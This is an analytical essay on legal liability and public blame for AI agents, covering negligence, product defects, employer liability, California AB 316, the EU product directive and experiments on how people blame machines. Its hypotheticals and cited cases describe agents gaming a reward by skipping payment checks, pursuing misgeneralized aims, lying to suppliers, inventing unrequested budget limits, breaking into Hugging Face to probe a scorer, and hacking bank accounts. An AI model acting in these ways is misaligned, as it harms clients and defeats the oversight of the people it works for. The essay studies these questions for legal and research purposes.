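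In the invoice cases so far, the company has lost its own money, so no client has a claim against it. The law is easier to follow if the company is a bookkeeping firm that pays its clients' bills, and each wrong payment costs a client $9,000. Courts often restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, but a firm that handles other people's money will usually owe them a duty of care, by contract if not otherwise.

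### Intent, care and defects

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind. The Model Penal Code, a draft code that has influenced many American states, recognizes four kinds of culpability: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Gervais and Nay point out in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can't observe a state of mind, so they infer it from conduct, for example from whether someone adapted to an obstacle. Courts also convict companies, which have no minds, by attributing employees' knowledge to them.

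Some torts (wrongs for which a victim can claim compensation), such as fraud and battery, also require intent. In American tort law, a person intends a result if she knows it is substantially certain to follow from what she does, even if she would rather it didn't. Taken literally, this rule would make ordinary errors intentional. For example, a firm whose agent misreads one total in 2,000 and handles 20,000 invoices a year has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of a year without an error. The rule would also mean that every car maker commits battery against the drivers who will eventually crash. American courts generally avoid these results by asking whether the defendant was nearly certain of harming a particular person or small group.

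In negligence cases, courts judge how well the defendant acted by an external standard. In *Vaughan v Menlove*, an 1837 English case, the defendant had built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him for weeks that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. It caught fire, and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had honestly followed his best judgement and shouldn't suffer for lacking the highest order of intelligence. The court held him to the standard of a man of ordinary prudence, because a standard that varied with each person's judgement would be too uncertain to apply.

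The best excuse for the invoice agent's misreading of the decimal was that it had read the total as well as it could. The court in 1837 did not accept that excuse even from a person. Courts make some allowance for children and people with physical disabilities, but usually not for an adult's poor judgement.

A claimant in a product liability case has to show that the product was defective, and can sometimes do so even if everyone who made it took care. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle. In American law, a design defect is a foreseeable danger that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. A product can also be defective because it lacks adequate warnings.

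The skipped check looks like a design defect, because the developer could have rewarded the agent for making correct payments instead of for clearing the queue. The agent that trusts familiar suppliers is harder to classify. Its aim differs from the one the developer intended, which suggests a manufacturing defect, and the developer would then be liable no matter how careful it had been. But lawyers normally use that category for one bad unit among many good ones, and every copy of this agent has the same learned aim. If a court called it a design defect, the client would have to propose a better design, perhaps one with more varied training data, and show that the danger was foreseeable.

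All this assumes that software is a product. American courts traditionally treated it as information or a service, but Gervais and Nay think this is changing. Their main example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a fourteen-year-old boy who killed himself after becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot. The company argued that the chatbot was a neutral tool for users' own expression. A federal court let the case continue. By Gervais and Nay's account, it considered whether the company's design choices had created an unreasonable risk, and did not treat the chatbot's lack of consciousness as decisive. The court ruled before anyone had proved the facts.

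### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) discuss the areas of law that require intent. They say that current AI programs don't have intentions in the way humans do. A firm might therefore reduce its liability in these areas by replacing an employee with a program. Ayres and Balkin think this substitution shouldn't lower anyone's duty of care.

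They propose two remedies. Where a legal rule requires intention, courts should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires a particular state of mind in a human defendant, courts should ask instead whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. If the work calls for more than ordinary care, the program's work should be held to that higher standard. This could matter to the bookkeeping firm, which may be a fiduciary (someone who must put a client's interests first).

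Ayres and Balkin also explain why courts sometimes ask what a person actually thought. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a threats case must show that the defendant had some understanding that his words were threatening, because a purely objective test might frighten people out of saying lawful things. A program has no liberty to protect and nothing can frighten it into silence, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection.

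The weakness of this argument is that the developer pays the damages, not the program, and the prospect of damages could deter a developer from releasing a useful product. Ayres and Balkin would presumably answer that a negligence standard penalizes only unreasonable risks. But the same is true of a negligence standard for threats, which the Supreme Court still thought too strict. Speech does, however, have a constitutional protection that invoice processing lacks.

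One of Ayres and Balkin's own examples is defamation. Suppose somebody asks a language model to list a man's crimes and it invents some. They compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because a model doesn't investigate a story before publishing it. They then ask whether its designers took reasonable care with the training data, the filters and the testing. If different companies trained the model, adapted it and offered it to the public, each would owe a duty that fits its role. A warning wouldn't excuse careless design, so the invoice agent's developer couldn't escape liability with a notice that the agent may pursue unintended goals.

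The main advantage of this approach is that nobody has to determine what the agent was aiming at. The misread decimal and the skipped check are both risks, and the court asks whether the people behind the agent did enough to reduce them. The presumption about intention works less well. People can foresee that the agent will occasionally misread a total, so a court that applied the presumption literally would have to find that the agent intended the error.

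### When an agent's conduct might count as intentional

Gervais and Nay agree that AI systems shouldn't be legal persons and that people must answer for what these systems do. But they want courts to keep using the concept of intention, because they think legal intent has never simply described what went on in someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious.

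Legal questions about AI systems can be divided into status, attribution and governance. Status is about whether an AI system is a legal person with rights. Attribution is about whether a court should treat the system's conduct as intentional for a given purpose, and whose conduct the court should consider it to be. Governance covers the insurance, regulation and compensation schemes that manage the risk. A court can attribute a system's conduct to a firm without giving the system any status, and conduct that counts as intentional in a tort case need not count as intentional in a criminal one.

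For attribution, Gervais and Nay list five factors. The table applies them roughly to two of the invoice cases.

| Factor in favour of treating conduct as intentional | Misread invoice | Skipped check |
|---|---|---|
| The system chooses its own means without human control | Yes | Yes |
| It persists towards a goal despite obstacles | No sign of it | Yes, if it looks for ways round the payment system |
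| Its design leads people to rely on it | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody can properly explain its behaviour | Yes | Partly, since the reward is known |
| It works in a high-risk setting, such as finance | Yes | Yes |

Only persistence clearly separates an agent that made a mistake from one that pursued a bad aim. The other factors mostly describe the system and its setting, which are the same in both cases. Opacity is an especially odd reason for calling conduct intentional, because a firm's inability to explain a payment is no evidence that the agent was trying to make it. Opacity makes more sense as the basis for a rule of evidence, and Gervais and Nay suggest that courts could draw conclusions against a defendant who controlled a system but can't explain what it did.

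Two experiments were designed to show that agents behave in ways courts associate with intent. The first had 50 trials, in which an agent had to build a piece of server software while files, permissions and settings failed. It tried new approaches instead of repeating failed commands, and never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times and regularly made up budget limits and cost constraints that weren't in their instructions.

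Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed much of the experimental set-up, ran the trials and did the preliminary evaluation with little human steering, so independent confirmation would be useful. The first experiment shows that an agent can persist towards an instructed goal, as a customer would want from a good tool, but not that it has an aim of its own. The invented budget limits are more troubling because nobody had asked for them.

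The two proposals would probably give different results for deceit. Suppose the invoice agent delays a payment by telling a supplier that the goods never arrived. Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the people behind the agent had taken reasonable care to prevent such lies. Gervais and Nay would apply the rule that a principal, the party for whom an agent acts, is generally bound by misrepresentations within the agent's authority. The firm could then be liable however careful it had been.

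### A formal definition of intention and blame

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention mathematically. The definition assumes that an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. Roughly, the agent intends a result when it would have had no reason to act as it did if the result had been certain to happen anyway.

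Suppose the agent that skips the check gives 1 point to clearing an invoice quickly and 0 to everything else, so skipping earns 1 and checking earns 0. If the invoice would clear just as quickly whether or not the agent checked it, the agent would have no reason to skip the check, so it must have intended speed. If a false invoice would go through whether or not the agent checked it, skipping would still be faster and earn more, so the agent did not intend the false payment, which was a side effect. An agent that got its point for paying the forger would intend the payment.

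Under the definition, an agent that cares about fraud but wrongly thinks it is extremely rare also intends speed and not the false payment. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether the skipped check came from a wrong aim or from poor judgement. Applying it also requires knowing the agent's values and beliefs, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone doesn't reveal them.

Whether an agent intends an outcome can depend on how an investigator describes the outcomes. If the investigator uses a single variable for "everything in the queue gets paid", and the queue includes false invoices, the agent intends to pay those too. Halpern accepts this, and has a similar result for the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it. In one version, the trolley stops only because it hits a man on the side track. The person who diverts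 it intends only to hit the man if the model has separate variables for hitting and killing him, but intends to kill him if the model has one variable for both.

Blame has its own formula, which doesn't mention intention. Let p be the probability of the harm given what the agent did, and p′ the probability if it had done something else. Let d be the extra cost of the alternative, or 0 if the alternative was no more expensive. The degree of blameworthiness, compared with that alternative, is

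(p − p′) × (N − d) / N.

If the alternative would not have made the harm less likely, the degree is 0. The number N sets how much cost counts as an excuse, and a larger N makes it a weaker one. If there are several alternatives, the degree is the highest that any of them gives.

Suppose a suspicious invoice has a 20% chance of being false, checking catches nine in ten false invoices, a check takes 1 unit of effort, and N is 10. The probability of paying a false invoice is 0.20 if the agent skips the check and 0.02 if it checks. The agent's degree of blameworthiness for skipping the check is 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.162.

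But if the agent believes that only 1% of such invoices are false, the calculation using its own beliefs gives 0.009 × 0.9 = 0.0081, a twentieth as much. Halpern allows the calculation to use the beliefs the agent should have had. His example is a doctor who honestly thinks a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read its warnings. The court in *Vaughan v Menlove* had to choose between the same two sets of beliefs. The choice makes no difference in the case of the undetectable forgery, because a check would not have made the payment any less likely, so the blame is zero either way.

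### The cost of a precaution

American judges sometimes make a similar comparison of risk and cost in negligence cases. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour while the man who looked after it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept somebody on board. He compared the burden of the precaution, B, with the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

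B < P × L.

Suppose the bookkeeping firm's agent handles 20,000 invoices a year and makes one error in 2,000, and each error costs a client $9,000. The firm should expect ten errors a year and a loss of $90,000. An independent check would cost $40,000 a year and catch eight errors in ten, saving $72,000. The check's cost should be compared with that saving, not the whole loss. The saving is larger than the cost, so the firm is negligent if it leaves the check out.

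| Error rate | Expected loss without the check | Loss the check would prevent | Cost of the check | Is leaving it out negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $180,000 | $144,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 2,000 | $90,000 | $72,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 4,000 | $45,000 | $36,000 | $40,000 | No |

If the developer improves its agent so that the error rate falls below one in 3,600, the firm no longer has a duty to run the check. At a rate of one in 2,000, the firm must run the check but doesn't have to add a second one of the same kind, because that would save only another $14,400. Two errors a year still get past the first check and cost clients $18,000. The firm doesn't owe them this money in negligence, because it took enough care, but it would under strict liability, where a defendant pays regardless of care.

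Real courts rarely have such neat figures. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, notes that the formula is controversial. He expects developers to argue that the benefits of AI outweigh even serious harms. He thinks it would be dangerous to accept their predictions of the benefits while their lawyers claim that the harms are unpredictable.

The formula suits failures of skill because a developer can measure an error rate and a firm knows the size of its payments. It is much less useful for learned aims. Suppose a criminal discovers that the agent trusts familiar suppliers, and could send 200 false invoices in their names before anyone noticed, costing the firm $1.8 million. A $40,000 check would stop eight in ten of the payments. If the chance of such a fraud in a given year is 1%, the expected loss is $18,000 and the check isn't worth buying. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss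 is $90,000 and the check would save $72,000. The firm can't tell from the agent's test record which figure is closer, since the tests included no false invoices from familiar suppliers.

A wrong aim can also make a precaution less effective. The check catches eight in ten ordinary errors, but an agent trying to empty the queue might learn which invoices the check covers and skip only those it doesn't cover. And weighing costs leaves out any objection to the aim itself. A clerk who knowingly pays a forger can't defend himself by showing that stopping him would have cost more.

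The *Bolam* test, which English courts apply to professionals, may be more helpful here. Under this test, a professional is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of her profession accepts, provided the practice stands up to logical scrutiny. Krook suggests that developers could use this defence as standards emerge for adversarial testing and outside audits. A court could then ask whether a developer had used accepted methods to look for bad aims, without estimating how likely those aims were. But a young industry's accepted methods may not be very good.

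### Employers' liability and the frolic

An employer can be liable for an employee's negligence without having been careless itself. Lawyers call this respondeat superior, Latin for "let the superior answer". The employee must have acted within the scope of the job, which in American law includes doing assigned work and other conduct subject to the employer's control. A clerk who negligently misreads a decimal point while doing assigned work is acting within that scope, so the firm is liable for the resulting harm.

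An employer may not be liable for harm an employee causes while pursuing business of his own. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), an English judge said that a master is liable if his servant takes a detour while driving on the master's business, but not if the servant is "on a frolic of his own". American law similarly excludes liability for an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. An employer can therefore escape liability if the employee had a bad aim, even where it would have been liable for his incompetence.

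It is unclear what would count as a frolic by an AI agent. If the invoice agent used the firm's computers to earn cryptocurrency for an account only it controlled, that would probably qualify. Skipping the check probably wouldn't, because the firm wants an empty queue and the agent is serving that purpose badly. The attack on Hugging Face is more debatable. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to break into another company, which suggests a frolic. But if METR is right that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scorer worked, they may have been trying to do well at their assigned task, which would make the attack closer to a detour.

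There are good reasons not to excuse a firm when its AI agent goes on a frolic. A clerk on a frolic has a life outside work, and his victim can sue him instead. The invoice agent has no money of its own. Any private aim it has came from training that the developer chose, and the firm chose what the agent could access. Gervais and Nay argue that a broad instruction widens the scope of an agent's employment, so a firm that told its agent to do whatever was needed to clear the queue would accept more of the risk.

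Ayres and Balkin's rule against substitution prevents a firm from being better off with an AI agent than with a clerk, but if a clerk's frolic would have excused the firm, treating the agent like a clerk would excuse it too. The rule is also hard to apply because an employer is normally liable only if the employee committed a tort, and an AI agent can't commit one because it isn't a legal person. A court could ask whether the conduct would have been a tort if a person had done it. Or it could avoid the issue by asking whether the firm was careless in choosing and supervising the agent, which Ayres and Balkin treat as a separate ground of liability.

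### New rules in California and the European Union

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the alleged harm. They can still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and show that someone else was partly at fault.

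According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, there were no examples of a defendant succeeding with the barred argument. Air Canada had tried a similar argument after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could fly first and apply for a bereavement discount later. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars.

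Business groups opposed the draft because they feared that courts would use it to exclude evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text answers this objection by expressly protecting evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. That protection also limits the statute's effect, because the developer of the agent that trusts familiar suppliers can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the agent's aim, even though it can't argue that the agent chose the aim by itself. The philosophers' responsibility gap could therefore reappear in court as a dispute about foreseeability. The statute still makes it harder for a defendant to use a system's autonomy as a complete defense.

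The European Union's new directive on defective products, Directive 2024/2853, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It is due to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When deciding this, a court must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after its release.

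The directive also requires the court to presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut this presumption. Someone harmed by a system's learned aim therefore wouldn't have to explain exactly what the system was trying to do. Manufacturers generally still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer might use this defence for an unexpected aim, although the published research on goal misgeneralization would weaken it.

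None of this would help the bookkeeping firm's clients. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial losses. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume a causal link in some fault-based claims, but in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

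### Crime, personhood and law-following AI

Criminal law is harder to adapt than civil law because a conviction expresses blame as well as imposing a penalty. Krook considers an AI agent that carries out a crime by hiring people online, possibly without any of them knowing the whole plan. He asks, in each of five scenarios, whether the user, the agent, the developer and the hired worker would be liable. Someone is clearly liable in only one of the 20 combinations, that of a user who deliberately tells the agent to commit a crime. In ten, liability depends on what the person knew or intended, or on negligence, and in nine Krook finds no liability.

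The gap is smaller than it looks. Krook holds that an agent can't be guilty under current law, so the agent alone must account for five of the nine combinations. The remaining cases are still a problem, especially when nobody can identify the user or when several agents pass instructions to one another.

Gervais and Nay would look for the crime in the decision to deploy the agent. Under the Model Penal Code, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, even if they don't foresee exactly how the harm will happen. In the blocked attempt, a firm that sees its agent repeatedly try to pay without a check and switches off the block to save time has knowingly accepted a risk. Losing money this way would rarely be a crime, but the same decision about an agent that dispenses medicine might be. A firm that deliberately avoids testing an agent might not escape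 liability either, because courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge.

Legislatures could also create offences of endangerment, which punish people for creating a serious risk even if no harm follows. Under such a law, it wouldn't matter whether the agent's dangerous behaviour came from its aims or from a lack of skill. Gervais and Nay warn that a badly drafted offence could discourage useful products, and think criminal law should be a last resort.

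Krook goes further, proposing strict liability for users when a risk is common knowledge and an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards, although he admits that this offence could catch legitimate researchers. For developers, he borrows an Australian idea called systems intentionality, by which a company's policies and working practices show its state of mind. A developer that rewarded speed and never tested whether its agent skipped checks would show its recklessness through those practices. The court would judge the developer's aims, which it can study in emails and budgets, without having to establish the agent's.

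Other proposals would change the legal status of the AI system itself. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons". Gervais and Nay think this status would shift blame away from the people who still have meaningful control. They discuss the view of legal scholars Thomas Buocz and Iris Eisenberger that legal personhood is only a bundle of legal rules. If that is right, the label matters much less than whether the rules clearly assign duties to developers, deployers and users. Some of the practical effects of personhood may already be available through companies, which are legal persons even when the AI system running them is not. Gervais and Nay say that in several American states an AI system can run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight.

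*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes imposing legal duties directly on AI agents. The law would require developers to design agents that refuse to act illegally, even for the people they serve. O'Keefe and colleagues think this matters most in government, where legal immunities often prevent victims from suing afterwards. The proposal is meant to add to the liability of the people behind an agent, not replace it.

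This proposal deals with aims, which the Hand formula handles badly. An agent that refused to break the law would not weigh a fine against the benefit of clearing its queue. But training an agent to obey the law is no more certain to work than training it to check invoices. The proposal would also do little for the bookkeeping firm's clients, because a law-abiding agent can still misread a decimal point. A law-following agent should refuse to pay an invoice it knows to be false, but the agent that skips the check does not learn whether the invoice is false.

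## How people assign blame to machines and their makers in experiments

Jurors bring their own ideas about blame into court, and customers, managers and journalists blame people and machines without consulting the law. Psychologists study these ideas by giving people a short story about a harm, changing a detail for some of them, and comparing their answers.

### The same act by a person and by a machine

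*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) reported more than 80 experiments that varied only whether a person or a machine had acted. The 5,904 participants lived in the United States. Each read about either a person or a machine, and 150 to 200 people read each version of a story. In one story, an excavator accidentally digs up a grave.

People judged the machine more harshly than the human when an accident caused physical harm, but judged the human more harshly when the act was unfair, mostly because they thought the human had intended it more. A simple dislike of machines therefore can't explain the results. Hidalgo and colleagues concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

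The conclusion rests on a statistical model of how people's ratings of an act's wrongness, W, depend on their ratings of its harm, H, and of how intentional it was, I:

W = a + b₁H + b₂I + b₃HI.

b₁ and b₂ measure what harm and intention add to wrongness separately. b₃ measures what they add in combination, so it matters most when somebody does serious harm on purpose. Hidalgo and colleagues found that judged wrongness rose mainly with harm for machines, and with harm multiplied by intention for humans.

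Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, fitted the same model to new answers about nine stories, most of them from the book. With ratings that run from 0 to 1, they obtained

human: W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI

machine: W = 0.199 + 0.334H + 0.216I + 0.158HI.

At the extremes, these equations give the following scores for wrongness.

| Act | Human | Machine |
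|---|---|---|
| Harmless and unintended | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Harmless but fully intended | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Very harmful but unintended | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Very harmful and fully intended | 0.96 | 0.91 |

People judge machines and humans most differently for severe accidents, which they consider much worse when a machine causes them. They are slightly harder on humans for intended acts. But intention also matters a good deal for machines, raising the score of a very harmful act from 0.53 to 0.91. *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo's article in Scientific American, goes too far, given these figures, in describing intent as irrelevant to how people judge machines.

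The model accounts for about half of the variation in how wrong people thought the human's acts were, but only about a quarter for the machines' acts. Participants also rated intention themselves, so some may have called an act intentional because they already thought it was wrong.

If the results carry over to the invoice agent, people would condemn it more than a clerk for misreading the decimal, and slightly less than a clerk for skipping the check. Whether the wrong was deliberate or a mistake would also affect their judgment less. This makes a difference of 0.60 on the scale when a human does serious harm, but only 0.37 when a machine does. In practice the difference for machines might be even smaller, because Hidalgo and colleagues found that people see either a lot of intention or very little in a human's act, while their ratings of machines' intention cluster together.

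### Machines that seem able to plan or feel

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the difference between humans and machines would shrink if the machine seemed to have more of a mind. They recruited 719 people in Britain and kept the answers of 625. One group read that Alice, the main character in every story, was human. The other four groups read that she was a machine, and their descriptions differed by a few words to make her seem more or less able to plan and act, and more or less able to feel.

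People judged Alice more like a human when she seemed able to plan. Averaged over all combinations of harm and intention, the gap between their judgements of Alice and of a human fell from 0.0675 to 0.0298. For the worst accidents, the simplified equations give a wrongness of 0.58 for the machine that seemed less able to plan, 0.41 for the one that seemed more able, and 0.37 for the human.

Whether a machine seemed able to feel made no consistent difference. These participants seem to have cared more about whether it could plan, whereas Véliz thinks that a machine can't be a moral agent unless it feels. The result about feeling is less certain than the one about planning. Zhang and colleagues kept only the effects that were statistically significant in two versions of their analysis and treated the others as zero, so they could have missed a small effect of feeling.

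### Whether people see a guilty mind

In the experiments described so far, participants had to infer what the machine intended. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told participants what the machine knew. They recruited 614 people in the United States and kept 513. Each participant read one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages a company's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or didn't, and either a dry season made many people ill or heavy rain prevented any harm.

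Ratings of wrongness were almost the same whether Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot, although Stuart and Kneer had expected people to judge the human most severely and the robot least. What Jarvis knew accounted for about 19% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, and whether anyone fell ill accounted for about 2%. Knowledge mattered about as much for the robot as for the employee and the company.

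This fits poorly with the slogan that people judge machines by outcomes. Perhaps people judge by the outcome when they have to guess what was going on in the machine, and by its knowledge when someone tells them what it knew. The experiments also didn't measure quite the same thing, because knowing about a harm is different from intending it.

The participants also rated how much blame Jarvis deserved, whether he knew that he would pollute the groundwater, and whether he wanted to. Later papers describe these results differently. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in a study of mock jurors, say that the human, the company and the robot received relatively similar ratings for blame and mental states. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, say the robot received less blame. A small difference would fit both descriptions. Someone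 who agrees that a robot "knew" about the pollution may mean only that it had the information.

All of these results are about imaginary machines, and the participants had probably never used anything like a current AI agent. Nguyen and colleagues report that almost half of American adults had used an AI chatbot by June 2026. If Zhang and colleagues are right about planning, people who use agents that visibly make plans should come to judge machines more as they judge humans.

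More recent experiments don't show a clear trend. Carro and Lagnado cite two from 2025. In one, people gave AI systems more of the responsibility in everyday collaboration, and in the other, they judged AI systems and humans about equally in a healthcare setting. Results are mixed even for cars. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both made mistakes, and a 2021 experiment in which they blamed automated drivers more.

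### Misuse, misalignment and the developer

Carro and Lagnado ran five studies with participants from Britain and the United States. In the basic story, a user named Henry Brown asks a widely available AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its clients lose millions. Participants rated how much each party had caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the result. Each rating was on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so blaming one party more did not require blaming another less.

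In the first study, 50 people gave the AI system an average blame rating of 78 and Brown 45. The second study, with about 160 people, varied which choices Brown made and which the system made. In the misuse version, Brown told the system to hack the bank. In the misalignment version, he asked only for money and the system chose the crime. In the third version, he only mentioned that he wanted to fund a political campaign, and the system decided that money would increase its own influence. The fourth study, also with about 160 people, added a developer to the first two versions.

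| Version | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User chooses the goal and the crime | 87 | 47 | not in the story |
| User chooses the goal, AI chooses the crime | 50 | 74 | not in the story |
| AI chooses both | 49 | 73 | not in the story |
| User chooses both, developer at fault | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| AI chooses the crime, developer at fault | 36 | 68 | 82 |

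Blame depended heavily on who had chosen the crime but very little on who had chosen the goal, although an AI system that seeks power for itself sounds much more alarming than one that carries out a vague request badly. Participants may have thought that deciding to rob a bank was bad enough whatever the reason.

Another study of 160 people reversed the roles. When the AI told Brown to generate money quickly and Brown chose to hack the bank, participants gave him an average blame of 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it made the same choice. They gave the party behind the vague instruction 50 if it was Brown and 26 if it was the AI. People were therefore more lenient towards a machine that did wrong on purpose, as Hidalgo and colleagues had also found. None of the stories was about an AI system that lost the money through lack of skill, so the studies can't show whether people would forgive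 that more readily.

The developer received a lot of blame in both versions. In the misuse version, its tests had shown that the system could find ways to attack banks, and it released the system anyway to beat its competitors. In the misalignment version, it had not done enough testing. The average blame was 78 in one version and 82 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. The misuse version also had a malicious user, whose guilt might have made the developer look better. That could explain why ignoring a known danger drew no more blame than failing to look for it.

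Adding the developer to the misalignment version lowered the average blame for Brown from 49.7 to 36.4. The AI's average fell from 73.8 to 68.5, which was not a statistically significant change. In the misuse version, neither party's blame changed significantly. Carro and Lagnado infer that adding another human affects how people judge the humans already in the story, but not how they judge the AI.

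The evidence for this is weak. The fall in Brown's rating was only just significant, and a direct test did not show that it was larger than the fall in the AI's. The comparison is also between different groups, who read slightly different stories. The version with the developer added that Brown had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which should have counted against him.

The fifth study suggests another explanation. Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. They added no new person, but in the misalignment version Brown's blame fell to 28, lower than when they added the developer. The language model received 70 and the tool 79. The user may look less important whenever a story describes more of what happened between his request and the harm.

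### Where the AI system's share of the fault goes

A court that divides damages needs shares that add up to 100%, and an AI system can't pay any of them. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide the fault for unintended harms. Each person judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a deletion of business files. Of the 398 resulting records, 389 passed a comprehension check.

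The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the deployer, a category that also covered the developer. Nguyen and colleagues then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

In the first round, 36% of participants gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. They did so in about a quarter of the records overall, but more often in cases where the deployer had contributed to the harm. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the files without asking anyone first. Another gave it 35%, but said it could delete only what the deployer's settings allowed.

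Jurors who thought the AI systems they used every day could plan or feel were hardly more likely to assign the AI a larger share of the blame. Zhang and colleagues changed how people saw the particular machine they were judging, so the two findings don't conflict.

Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" to mean the shift of the AI's share of the blame to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Their example is three jurors who divided the fault for a leaked manuscript identically in the first round.

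| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first round | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| First juror, second round | 10 | 55 | 35 | excluded |
| Second juror, second round | 12 | 47 | 41 | excluded |
| Third juror, second round | 25 | 30 | 45 | excluded |

The first juror gave the AI's whole 15% to the deployer, so by this standard nothing leaked. The second gave 2 points to the victim and 6 to the user, so 8 points leaked. The third gave 15 to the victim and 10 to the user, so 25 points leaked.

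The second juror may simply have kept the other three parties' shares in the same proportions. If s is a party's share in the first round and the AI's share is a, its new share would then be

100s / (100 − a).

Removing the AI's 15% and rescaling the other shares to total 100% raises the victim's share from 10% to 11.8%, the deployer's from 40% to 47.1% and the user's from 35% to 41.2%. After rounding, these match the second juror's answer, so nothing leaked in that case by this more lenient standard. The third juror still gave the victim about 13 points too many and the user about 4 too many.

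Jurors had given the AI some of the fault in 97 of the records that passed the check. By the strict standard, fault leaked in 71 of them, or 73%. It went only to the user in 31, only to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. The proportional standard can't apply to two records in which jurors gave the AI all the fault. By that standard, fault leaked in 26 of the other 95, or 27%. It went only to the user in 13, only to the victim in 10 and to both in 3.

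Most of the difference between 73% and 27% comes from a disagreement about what the deployer owes. Under the strict standard, the deployer should answer for everything its system does, as an employer often must for an employee. Under the proportional standard, the remaining parties should share the AI's part according to their own fault. Nguyen and colleagues don't commit to the strict standard, but if it is wrong, the jurors were right to do much of what was counted as "leakage".

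The smaller figure may also include some ordinary inconsistency in jurors' answers. Every juror went through the same two rounds, so no comparison group shows how much people change their answers when nobody removes the AI. The answers were also fairly rough. When one party had a greater duty and ability to prevent the harm than another, jurors gave it at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. But when two parties were alike in these respects, their shares were within ten points of each other in only 37% of comparisons.

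Leakage can cost a victim money when his compensation is reduced in proportion to his own fault. If the bookkeeping firm's client lost $9,000 and a jury divided the fault as the third juror did, his compensation would drop from $8,100 to $6,750 only because the jury could no longer blame the AI. The user in the accounts department would also bear more of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to the "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for cases where the nearest human operator takes too much of the responsibility.

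In a third round, the jurors learned some of the rules that determine payments from shares of fault, and saw on screen what each party would pay. Few changed their division of fault enough to cross a threshold at which the payment jumps. One who did lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to keep his compensation, and gave almost the same explanation as before. Jurors' stated reasons may therefore not reliably show why they blame someone.

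### From who gets the blame to who deserves it

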